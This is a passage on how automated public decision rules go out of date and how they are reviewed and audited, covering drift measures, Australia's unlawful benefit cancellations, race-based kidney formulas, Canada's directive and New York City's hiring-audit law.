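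Under a "best interests" test, delegates would also seldom use the power to reduce funding, because more help is nearly always in an older person's interests. If the budget is fixed, each increase leaves less for others, including people who are still waiting. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story, says more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June. But it also reports an MP's statement that the government had spent A$1.4 billion less than planned in the previous financial year. The minister blamed a lack of capacity among care providers. If so, lowering one person's classification would not necessarily bring another person's care forward, and the argument from a limited budget is weaker.

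A Senate committee took up the question in an interim report in November 2026. Its inquiry also covers financial hardship and the effect on hospitals, according to the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Support at Home Program*. HeadTopics says the report makes 19 recommendations, including an immediate change to the law so that people can intervene at the point of assessment. Senators argued that the two algorithms often underestimate what people need. Senators from Labor, the governing party, reserved their position until the final report. The committee has extended its inquiry by a year.

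The government has ordered an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish the results in the first half of 2027. An override could become law before then, but the reviewers would still have to find out whether the rules give people enough care. They would need records of what happened to people at each level after the services began, which the experts who scored the original answers did not have.

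## How a fixed rule goes out of date and how it is re-examined

The independent review of Australia's aged care tool followed months of public complaints. A rule can also go wrong without anyone complaining, because the software keeps giving the same answers while people, services and laws change. Finding such faults requires a rule review, in which people periodically re-examine the decision rule itself rather than individual cases.

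### Four kinds of drift

Drift is a change in the population, the data or the world that makes a fixed rule less accurate or less suitable. For example, if a large retirement development opens in the home-care agency's area, more applicants will be frail, and a budget that used to cover everyone above the threshold will run out. A trained model will also be used on kinds of applicant who were rare in the old files.

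Sometimes the same facts come to mean something different. For example, the imitation model adds five extra hours for living alone, which is too few once local families have moved away, even though the entries on the form look the same.

The law or the agency's policy can also change while the code still follows the old version. Finally, a rule can affect the data used to train the next model. If the agency refuses care to people whose health then gets worse, their hospital records become part of that data.

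### Measuring drift

Lenders have long used a simple measure of change in a population, the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides people into bands by score and compares each band's share of applicants now with its share when the rule came into use:

```
PSI = sum over all bands of
      (share now − share at launch) × ln(share now / share at launch)
```

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If every share is unchanged, the index is zero. Suppose the home-care agency uses its points table and finds the following.

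| Points | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 (no care) | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| 4–7 (ten hours) | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| 8–12 (twenty hours) | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.130 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 counts as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate and anything higher as large. These limits have no deeper justification, and they mislead when there are few applicants. With ten bands and only 100 applicants in each period, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.18 on average.

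The agency's index of 0.130 is moderate, but its average allocation has risen 28%, from 9 hours per applicant to 11.5. The index can't show why. Applicants may be frailer, or assessors may have learnt which answers get their clients more hours.

The index also does not detect a change in how the facts relate to the outcome, because the mix of scores can stay the same. To detect such a change, the agency has to compare predictions with outcomes. If its hospital model gave 500 people an 8% chance of admission within a year, about 40 of them should have been admitted in that time. If 75 were, the link between the facts and the outcome has probably changed. This check comes at least a year late, because the model predicts admissions over twelve months.

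### Rules that change their own data

Predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to suggest where to send patrols, is the best-studied case of a rule that affects its own data. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published algorithm on police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police had recorded offences mostly in poorer, largely non-white districts, and the algorithm would have sent patrols back to those districts. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its predictions for those places rose further.

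In a hypothetical case, two districts have equal crime, but last year's records happen to show 12 offences in one and 10 in the other. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and it finds an offence every second day. After 100 days the records show 62 offences in the first district and still 10 in the second, so the first appears to have about six times as much crime.

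Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed a less extreme version in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). In their model, police divide patrols between two districts in proportion to recorded crime. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, it eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. They propose giving less weight to an offence discovered by police the more likely a patrol was to be there. This can only work if every district gets some patrols.

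Both studies rely on simulation or mathematics, and the field evidence is less alarming. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols directed by an algorithm and patrols directed by human analysts. Two of the three had co-founded the company that sold the software. The result doesn't rule out feedback, since the analysts worked from crime records too and may have repeated the patterns in them.

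Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues named the general problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce gives the same model. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if, among other conditions, the data change only slightly when the model changes.

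The home-care agency doesn't meet that condition. Suppose again that people like the 81-year-old woman have an 8% chance of going into hospital with twenty hours of care and a 30% chance with none. The agency retrains its model every year on the previous year's records and keeps its thresholds at 10% and 25%.

| Year | Prediction | Hours given | Share who go into hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | None | 30% |
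| 2 | 30% | Twenty | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | None | 30% |

Each new model fits the past year's data perfectly but mispredicts the next year's. Perdomo and colleagues add that even a stable model, meaning one that retraining no longer changes, may not be the best available, because retraining treats the effects of the model's decisions as fixed.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Data on applicants can't show that a law has changed. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, unemployed people and some others on benefits must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Private employment providers set most of the tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations writes the policy, and Services Australia, the benefits agency, decides on penalties. The framework runs on a largely automated computer system.

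Someone who misses tasks without a valid reason collects demerits. After five demerits and two checks on whether they are capable of doing the tasks, they enter the "Penalty Zone". A first failure there costs them one week's payment, and a second costs two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, and they have to wait four weeks and then reapply.

Before a cancellation, an official at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment at once. This followed the law at the time, under which the payment "must" be reduced or cancelled. On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may", so officials also had to decide whether a penalty was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment but came later the same day.

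Neither agency changed the software, and officials did not consider the new question, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). An official had looked at every case in which the system cancelled a payment, but only to answer the old question. The system went on cancelling payments for more than two years, applying a decision that Parliament had made in 2018 and withdrawn in 2022, which is a clear example of the encoding view.

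The department had asked for the amendment because it believed the change would bring the law closer to existing practice. Its policy staff thought the lawyers knew that cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. In April 2021, Services Australia staff asked for more detail on the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting four days later, the department wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

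### Why the quality checks missed the error

Both agencies had quality checks, but more checks of the same kind would not have helped. The department tested whether new versions of the software followed its business rules, the instructions that staff had derived from the law, but those rules were out of date. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the legislation did not support. But they too assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman thinks they would have been unlikely to find the fault.

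Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, without a public announcement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, was unsure whether the department should have acted in September, but thought it knew enough to act by March. In his view, the department had shifted the risk that it was wrong onto the job seekers.

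As a safeguard, the 2022 law also required the head of the department to establish a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as fairness, transparency and freedom from bias. The department drafted one but delayed it to keep it consistent with wider government work on automation, and in August 2025 it had still not established the framework.

### How many people lost payments

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Anderson's second report, counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives 9,642, apparently because the first report prints the footnote number 2 directly after 964. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits* gives 1,009, which matches the 964 plus 45 people whose payments the system cancelled under another section after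 the pause.

The 964 people had their payments cancelled without a step that the law required. Some might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but 16% of people using the employment service, and 24% of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the scheme unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses the agency had caused. He also mentions concerns about cancellations under the other section, and cites a Guardian analysis that estimated more than 300,000 people were affected.

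### Race in kidney-function estimates

In medicine, the users of one rule did re-examine its assumptions, but only after two decades. Doctors judge kidney function by how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring this directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. In 1999 Andrew Levey and colleagues published a formula that became widely used, based on 1,628 patients with kidney disease. Black patients in the study had better measured kidney function than other patients with the same creatinine level, so the formula multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.18. Levey and colleagues suggested that greater average muscle mass might explain the difference.

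Researchers refitted the formula in 2009 to a larger and more varied group of patients. The multiplier fell to 1.16, but race stayed in the formula.

It affected who could get a transplant. In the United States, a patient who isn't yet on dialysis starts building up waiting time for a kidney when the estimate falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was given 20.9 instead, and couldn't start building up time until the disease got worse.

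After growing criticism from doctors and medical students, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020. In September 2021 it recommended a new formula that does not use race. Lesley Inker and colleagues (2021) had tested the alternatives in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The figures are median errors, in the same units as the threshold of 20.

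| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula with the race multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | Unchanged |
| 2021 formula, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new formula is therefore no more accurate overall than the old one. It errs by similar amounts for both groups, in opposite directions, and doesn't require a laboratory to classify anyone by race. The task force openly made a value judgement about whether that was worth some lost accuracy for other patients.

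The American transplant network banned race-based estimates in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral formula and to credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 people had been credited with an average of two years. Other candidates moved down the waiting list as a result.

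None of the four kinds of drift explains this change. The old formula predicted kidney function about as well in 2021 as in 2009, but doctors had become less willing to treat race as a biological measurement. A monitoring program that checked only for falling accuracy would not have flagged the formula.

### Why retraining is no substitute

The 2009 revision of the kidney formula was, in effect, retraining. Researchers used better data and improved the fit, but they kept race as a factor, which later caused the dispute, because refitting estimates the size of a factor without testing whether it should be included. In 2021, the task force decided to remove race before the formula was refitted. Refitting without race roughly halved the error that simply deleting the multiplier would have caused for Black patients.

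Retraining the home-care agency's hospital model would also leave its target and 10% threshold unchanged. If the 81-year-old woman complains that the agency measures the wrong thing, retraining can't address her complaint, because the training data have no place for it. A checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), includes evidence that user feedback feeds into "AI model re-training, or system updates". Only a system update could address a complaint like hers, and only if someone with authority over the target reads it.

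### How a rule review works

Reviewing a rule should not depend on someone suspecting a fault. The simplest trigger is a scheduled date, which ensures that even a rule nobody complains about is reviewed. A review should also start when a drift measure passes a preset limit or when the law or policy behind the rule changes. A change of law should trigger a review even if its drafters expect no practical effect, because Australia's employment department wrongly expected none from one such change.

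Patterns in overrides and appeals can also prompt a re-examination of a rule. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides and to use patterns of disagreement when they update a rule. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials overturned a high proportion of the employment providers' decisions, and recommended that the department use this information to target its checks and report back to the providers. A high rate of overturned decisions is a good reason to re-examine the rule, though it doesn't prove that the rule is wrong.

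The review needs people who between them know the law, the policy, the code and the work. For the home-care agency, that means a lawyer, a policy officer, a programmer, an assessor and someone who speaks for applicants. They should meet to compare the current law with what the software does, step by step. In Australia each team knew part of the answer and assumed another team knew the rest. The Ombudsman's guidance to agencies, quoted in his first report, says testing should begin with the legislation, take place after every modification and continue throughout the system's life.

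The reviewers then reopen the assumptions in each part of the rule.

| Part | What the home-care agency has assumed | Question for the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The handbook still matches the law | Has any wording changed, and what does it now require? |
| Facts | One week of answers represents normal life | Whom does the form describe badly? |
| Weights | Living alone is worth five hours | Is this still true, and can anyone justify it? |
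| Target | Hospital admission stands for need | Would falls or unmet personal care be a better measure? |
| Threshold | A wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful grant | Do the managers accept that ratio? |

After the re-examination, somebody has to decide whether to keep, amend or suspend the rule. The power to suspend it should belong to a named official outside the team that runs the system, since that team will have to explain the fault and deal with the backlog, and so may be reluctant to suspend it. The agency should also settle beforehand how much doubt about the rule justifies suspending it. If it waits for final legal advice, as the employment department could have done until September 2024, people go on losing money.

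The effect of suspending a rule depends on what the rule does. When Australia stopped its cancellations, people kept their payments. If the home-care agency stopped allocating hours, new applicants would get nothing, so it needs a fallback, such as letting assessors set the hours by hand.

### How many cases to check

Reviewers usually also want to re-decide a sample of real cases. If a share e of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − e) multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of at least one error, this must be no more than 5%:

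```
(1 − e)^n ≤ 0.05,  so  n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

e = 1%:    n = 299
e = 0.1%:  n = 2,995
```

The number of random cases reviewers must check to have a 95% chance of finding an error is roughly three divided by the error rate. Conversely, if they check 299 random cases and find no error, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In a system that decides 200,000 cases a year, a 1% error rate would still mean 2,000 wrong decisions.

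These sample sizes are sufficient only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 40%, the sample needed to detect a 1% error rate rises from 299 cases to 748. A random sample is also a poor way to find faults confined to a small group, like the coding mistake in Arkansas that affected people with cerebral palsy. A fault that affects one case in a thousand has about a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 299. Reviewers should therefore draw extra cases from groups that the rule treats specially or that its designers may have overlooked.

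Reviewing more files does not help if reviewers use the wrong standard. Every cancellation that Australia's system made under the amended section was unlawful, so a reviewer could have found the error by comparing a single file with the new wording. But a reviewer who checked 2,995 files against the old business rules could have passed them all.

### Canada's directive

Canada has one of the most detailed official requirements to re-examine automated rules, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before using a system, a department must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This questionnaire places the system at one of four levels, based on how serious and lasting its effects on people are likely to be. At the two highest levels, III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The department's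 deputy head must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

The version of the directive before the June 2025 amendments also required departments to update the assessment "on a scheduled basis", including when the system's functions or scope changed. Departments also had to monitor outcomes on a schedule to check that the system complied with the legislation behind it, which is the check the Australian agencies lacked. But the directive set no interval. Its example of a trigger was a change in the system, whereas in Australia the law changed and the system stayed the same. The directive required independent expert review only before launch.

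Canada's directive on automated decisions also leaves out many older systems, whose rules have had the most time to go out of date. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems developed or procured after April 2020.

In late 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed stronger duties for departments. They would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. A senior official would also have to approve a summary of how each system met the requirements. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the June 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability and improved testing and monitoring.

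Evidence of compliance is thin and mostly concerns the period before launch. In *CIMM* (2023), a parliamentary briefing, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) said that nobody had found it in breach of the directive, that it had scored perfectly on the subject in a government management report, and that it had published more impact assessments than any other department. But *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, in The Conversation, counted only 18 published assessments across the government by spring 2024, five years after the directive began.

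A government register published in November 2025 lists 409 AI systems in 42 federal bodies. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because many of the systems make no decisions about people and need no assessment. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied every entry and concluded that the register hides the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems depend on. They list fields for a system's capabilities, data sources and vendor, among others, but none for overrides, complaints or the outcome of a rule review. An outsider therefore can't tell from these entries whether a department has re-examined a rule since launch.

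### Revision and equal treatment over time

Frequent revision brings back some of the inconsistency that an agency adopts a fixed rule to remove. If the home-care agency changes its threshold in April, a man assessed in March and a neighbour with identical answers assessed in May will get different hours of care. A new rule can also upset the arrangements people have made around an earlier decision, even when their circumstances haven't changed, as Tammy Dobbs found in Arkansas.

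Changes also introduce mistakes. In Australia's compliance system, two early faults kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. Repairing them caused a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Deloitte examined the software in 2025 and found that design flaws and the unexpected effects of repeated changes had harmed job seekers.

Reviewing a rule doesn't oblige anyone to change it, however, and the case for keeping it depends on the reason for the proposed change. That case is weakest when the rule is unlawful. If the system unlawfully cancels a person's payment in June, it doesn't help that person that others were treated the same way in May. The agency should stop applying the rule at once and correct the earlier cases too, as the transplant network did with waiting times.

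A change of judgement, such as a new threshold, can usually wait for a fixed date. The agency can announce it, consult on it and let people keep their current hours until their next assessment. This costs more for a while, but those people didn't cause the revision.

Retraining for a small gain in accuracy needs the most justification. An old version and a retrained one can be about equally accurate and still score many people differently, as Lee and colleagues' two admissions models did. Before switching, the agency can run both versions on the same files and count how many people would gain or lose hours. If 900 of 10,000 outcomes change and the error rate falls only from 5% to 4.9%, the agency should probably keep the old version.

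Reviews take effort, and the intervals between them tend to grow. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) provided for its own review every six months. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the interval to two years. That may well be sensible for a policy document, but it is nearly as long as the Australian error lasted. A rule that stops people's income therefore needs a review whenever the law changes, as well as scheduled reviews.

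## What audits of decision systems test

An organisation that reviews its own rule may accept an assumption it should question, as the Australian checkers did when they took automatic cancellation to be lawful. In an audit, someone who doesn't run the system compares it with a stated standard. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that laws requiring audits of AI often leave the word "audit" vague. In practice, the standard is the text of a law or policy, past human decisions, later outcomes, or a requirement to treat groups equally, and auditors can find only the faults it would expose.

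### One model, four standards

Suppose the home-care agency's assessors used to give applicants born abroad fewer hours than others with the same needs, and the form recorded country of birth. The model trained to reproduce their decisions then learns to deduct three hours if an applicant was born abroad. Four auditors examine the model, each using a different standard.

| Standard | What the auditor compares | Result | How a faulty system could still pass |
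|---|---|---|---|
| Law or policy text | The formula with a legal ban on discrimination by national origin | Fails, because of the deduction | The text is vague or itself unfair |
| Past human decisions | The model's packages with the assessors' in 1,000 files kept out of training | Passes, with 930 matches | It copies the assessors' bias |
| Later outcomes | Falls and hospital admissions among people with the same needs | Fails if those born abroad do worse | Relatives provide the missing hours |
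| Equal treatment of groups | The share of each group that gets twenty hours | Fails, with 28% against 40% | The groups differ in need |

Like those of the program at St George's, the model's decisions closely match those of the assessors it copied, partly because it reproduces their bias. An auditor who finds high agreement still has to examine the assessors for bias.

The outcome audit may or may not find that applicants born abroad fare worse. If daughters and neighbours make up the missing hours of care, these applicants may have no more falls than anyone else, and the auditor will see no difference. The agency keeps no record of this unpaid work.

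### The impact ratio

Auditors who compare groups often use the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For the home-care model:

```
impact ratio = 28% / 40% = 0.70
```

American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination.

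The ratio compares the share of each group that gets twenty hours, but it doesn't account for how many in each group need them. For example, suppose there are 100 applicants born abroad and 100 born locally. Forty of the local applicants need twenty hours and all 40 get them, while 80 of those born abroad need twenty hours and only 40 get them. The ratio is 1.00, even though half of the applicants born abroad who need twenty hours go without them. If instead only 28 of those born abroad need twenty hours and all 28 get them, the ratio is 0.70, but this does not indicate unfairness.

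The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The agency turned down 72% of applicants born abroad and 60% of the others for the larger package. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.83, which is above the usual threshold, even though the decisions are the same. The ratio also doesn't show how much chance contributed. With 100 people in each group, a gap of at least 12 percentage points would occur about 7% of the time even if the system treated both groups alike. With 1,000 in each group, a gap that large would almost never occur.

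### Methods and access

To inspect code, an auditor needs the program, its settings and proof that the organisation runs that version. In Arkansas, the vendor used a version of the algorithm that officials had not knowingly chosen. Inspection works well for a points table, where each rule is a readable line, and for a simple formula, where it would reveal a deduction for a foreign birthplace. It is much less informative for a model made of hundreds of decision trees.

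Test cases with known answers require less access, because the auditor only submits invented applicants and checks the results. A tester who knew the law could have found Colorado's unlawful income limit by submitting one invented cancer patient whose income was above it.

In a paired test, the auditor submits the same case twice with one attribute changed. If the model awards three fewer hours in each of 200 home-care cases when only the birthplace changes, it is responding to birthplace. The auditor can establish this without knowing how many hours each person should receive. If the agency then deletes birthplace and retrains the model, the new model may deduct hours for a postcode where many immigrants live. Changing only the birthplace would then have no effect, and the auditor would miss the penalty unless she also varied the postcode or compared actual results for immigrants and non-immigrants.

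Outcome analysis needs individual records that show what later happened to each person and which groups they belong to. These are the records organisations are least willing to release. Obermeyer and colleagues could audit the health-cost software from outside only because a hospital gave them such records. Even with full access, auditors face the selective labels problem, in which past decisions affect whose outcomes can be observed.

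Auditors can examine records and staff practice to learn about the parts of a system outside the software. They can use contracts, override logs, complaints and interviews to find out whether reviewers read the files and whether anyone acts on a warning. Uber lost in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal because it hadn't supplied this kind of evidence.

Audits that seem simple can require more access than expected. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that an auditor must at least be able to submit cases to the tool to create test data, and needs some insight into the tool to choose a sensible test of statistical significance. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), about software that the Dutch student-finance agency used, lists restricted data, disputes over who counts as a legitimate auditor and uncertainty about which measure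 of fairness suits the case as difficulties.

### New York City's hiring law

The best-studied audit requirement is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor examine them every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor calculates the ratios from the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a low one.

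Employers largely decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights a tool's score at 30% and an interview and a work sample at 35% each could therefore fall outside the law, even though a competitor using the same software could be covered.

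For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits in October and November 2023, as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Employers that posted neither may have broken the law, used no such tool or decided that theirs didn't count, and outsiders couldn't tell which. The paper calls this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' inquiries, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

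Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. The fine for not publishing can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost much more. Employers with low ratios may therefore have withheld their audits, which would make the published results better than is typical of hiring software.

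### Inside the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 in 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in this larger collection. This is compatible with the earlier result because an audit reports many ratios, and a single one below 0.8 is enough to include the audit in the 53%.

Their more serious finding concerns missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors left these people out of the ratios. Suppose 50 home-care applicants had left their birthplace blank, on top of the 100 born abroad, and the local rate stays at 40%:

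```
all 50 born abroad, none given twenty hours:  28/150 = 18.7%   ratio 0.47
all 50 born abroad, all given twenty hours:   78/150 = 52.0%   ratio 1.30
```

The group with the reported ratio of 0.70 could therefore be anywhere from severely disadvantaged to clearly advantaged. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the New York audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The calculation assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which they acknowledge is extreme. If the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the share below 0.8 falls to 28%.

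Some audits used data that had little to do with real hiring. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which doesn't test the hiring tool. Auditors may also pool real data from many employers. Readers often can't tell how many of the applicants, if any, came from the employer that posted the report, and that employer may use a different threshold from the others.

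### Auditing the enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well New York City had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. To test staff practice, the auditors called the city's general hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a consultancy that sells audits of hiring tools, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

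The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, including problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence and the data. The companies came from researchers' and civil-liberties campaigners' lists of employers with published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

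The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, the two steps most likely to show whether non-compliance is widespread.

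Enforcement may since have become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026. In October it proposed a rule to prevent firms from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. Self-reporting is also a problem with the city's own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a later Comptroller audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, though that doesn't show the list is complete.

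### The Netherlands Court of Audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, examines how agencies manage their algorithms as well as what the algorithms produce. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) set out a framework for this because the government had no common list of basic requirements. The court then applied the framework to nine algorithms and published the results in May 2022 as *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*.

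The three algorithms that met the requirements decided whether someone was medically fit to drive, matched traffic fines to number plates and checked benefit payments. Most of the failures were in management. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of these, the identity-data office, couldn't verify for itself that its software assessed passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias.

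An impact ratio would have missed most of these faults. But an agency can control an algorithm well and still build it around a poor target. The points table could meet every requirement for access and documentation while giving everyone too few hours.

The minister responsible for digital government promised immediate action, but the Court of Audit found the replies of the police and the migration service worrying. By February 2026, nearly four years after the audit, NL Times was reporting moves to discontinue the police system. Other systems had not had such scrutiny. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that in October 2024 the court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. About half lacked a proper risk assessment, and only 5% were in the public register. In February 2026, DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used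 error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported justice inspectors' findings about software that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model for bias from the start and still abandoned it. A joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025. The model, called Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud for staff to investigate. Its developers trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations and left out nationality, gender and age. Tests nevertheless showed that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

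The developers reweighted the training data until the gap had largely closed. When the city piloted the model on live applications in 2023, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation, yet was little better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project late that year.

The corrected model had met a standard of equal treatment on old cases but failed it on new ones. The old cases were people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, and they may have differed from ordinary applicants. Only a live trial could settle whether the model met the standard in practice, and the city could see that the model added little only because it measured caseworkers too. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project because it objected to the city treating applicants as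 suspects at all, and evening out the errors between groups would not have answered that objection.

### Systems that only select cases

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses models to choose which benefit claims its staff should examine. One model scores almost a million requests a year for advances, which are early payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that the department's fairness analyses of this and other models found disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. Big Brother Watch campaigns against such systems, but it relies on the department's own documents here. A disparity in flags doesn't prove unfairness, since groups may differ in how often their claims contain errors, but the department would have to show that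 they do.

In November 2026 the DWP disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model to pick Universal Credit claims for "Targeted Case Reviews", in which staff check whether a payment is correct. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department replied to critics that a member of staff will always decide each selected case. The department also said the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, said only 21% of reviews find a payment error.

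The department's reply concerns what happens after selection, but good decisions on individual files can't correct an imbalance in who is selected. Suppose two groups have 10,000 claimants each, and 500 claims in each group are wrong. A model selects 1,000 people from the first group and 200 from the second for review, and 21% of those selected in each group have errors. Even if staff decide every selected case correctly, they will correct 210 claims in the first group and 42 in the second. They will also review 790 people in the first group and 158 in the second without finding an error.

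To audit such a model, the DWP would also need to review some claims chosen at random. If 21% of the claims the model selects contain errors, compared with 5% of random claims, it saves a lot of staff time and spares many people a review. The model adds almost nothing if the random rate is 20%. The department says it must keep some of the criteria secret to protect the benefit system, but an outside auditor could examine them in confidence and publish the error rates.

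### Who pays, what counts and who must act

Local Law 144 bars auditors who have a financial interest in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year if it is unhappy with the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that graded tools as "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

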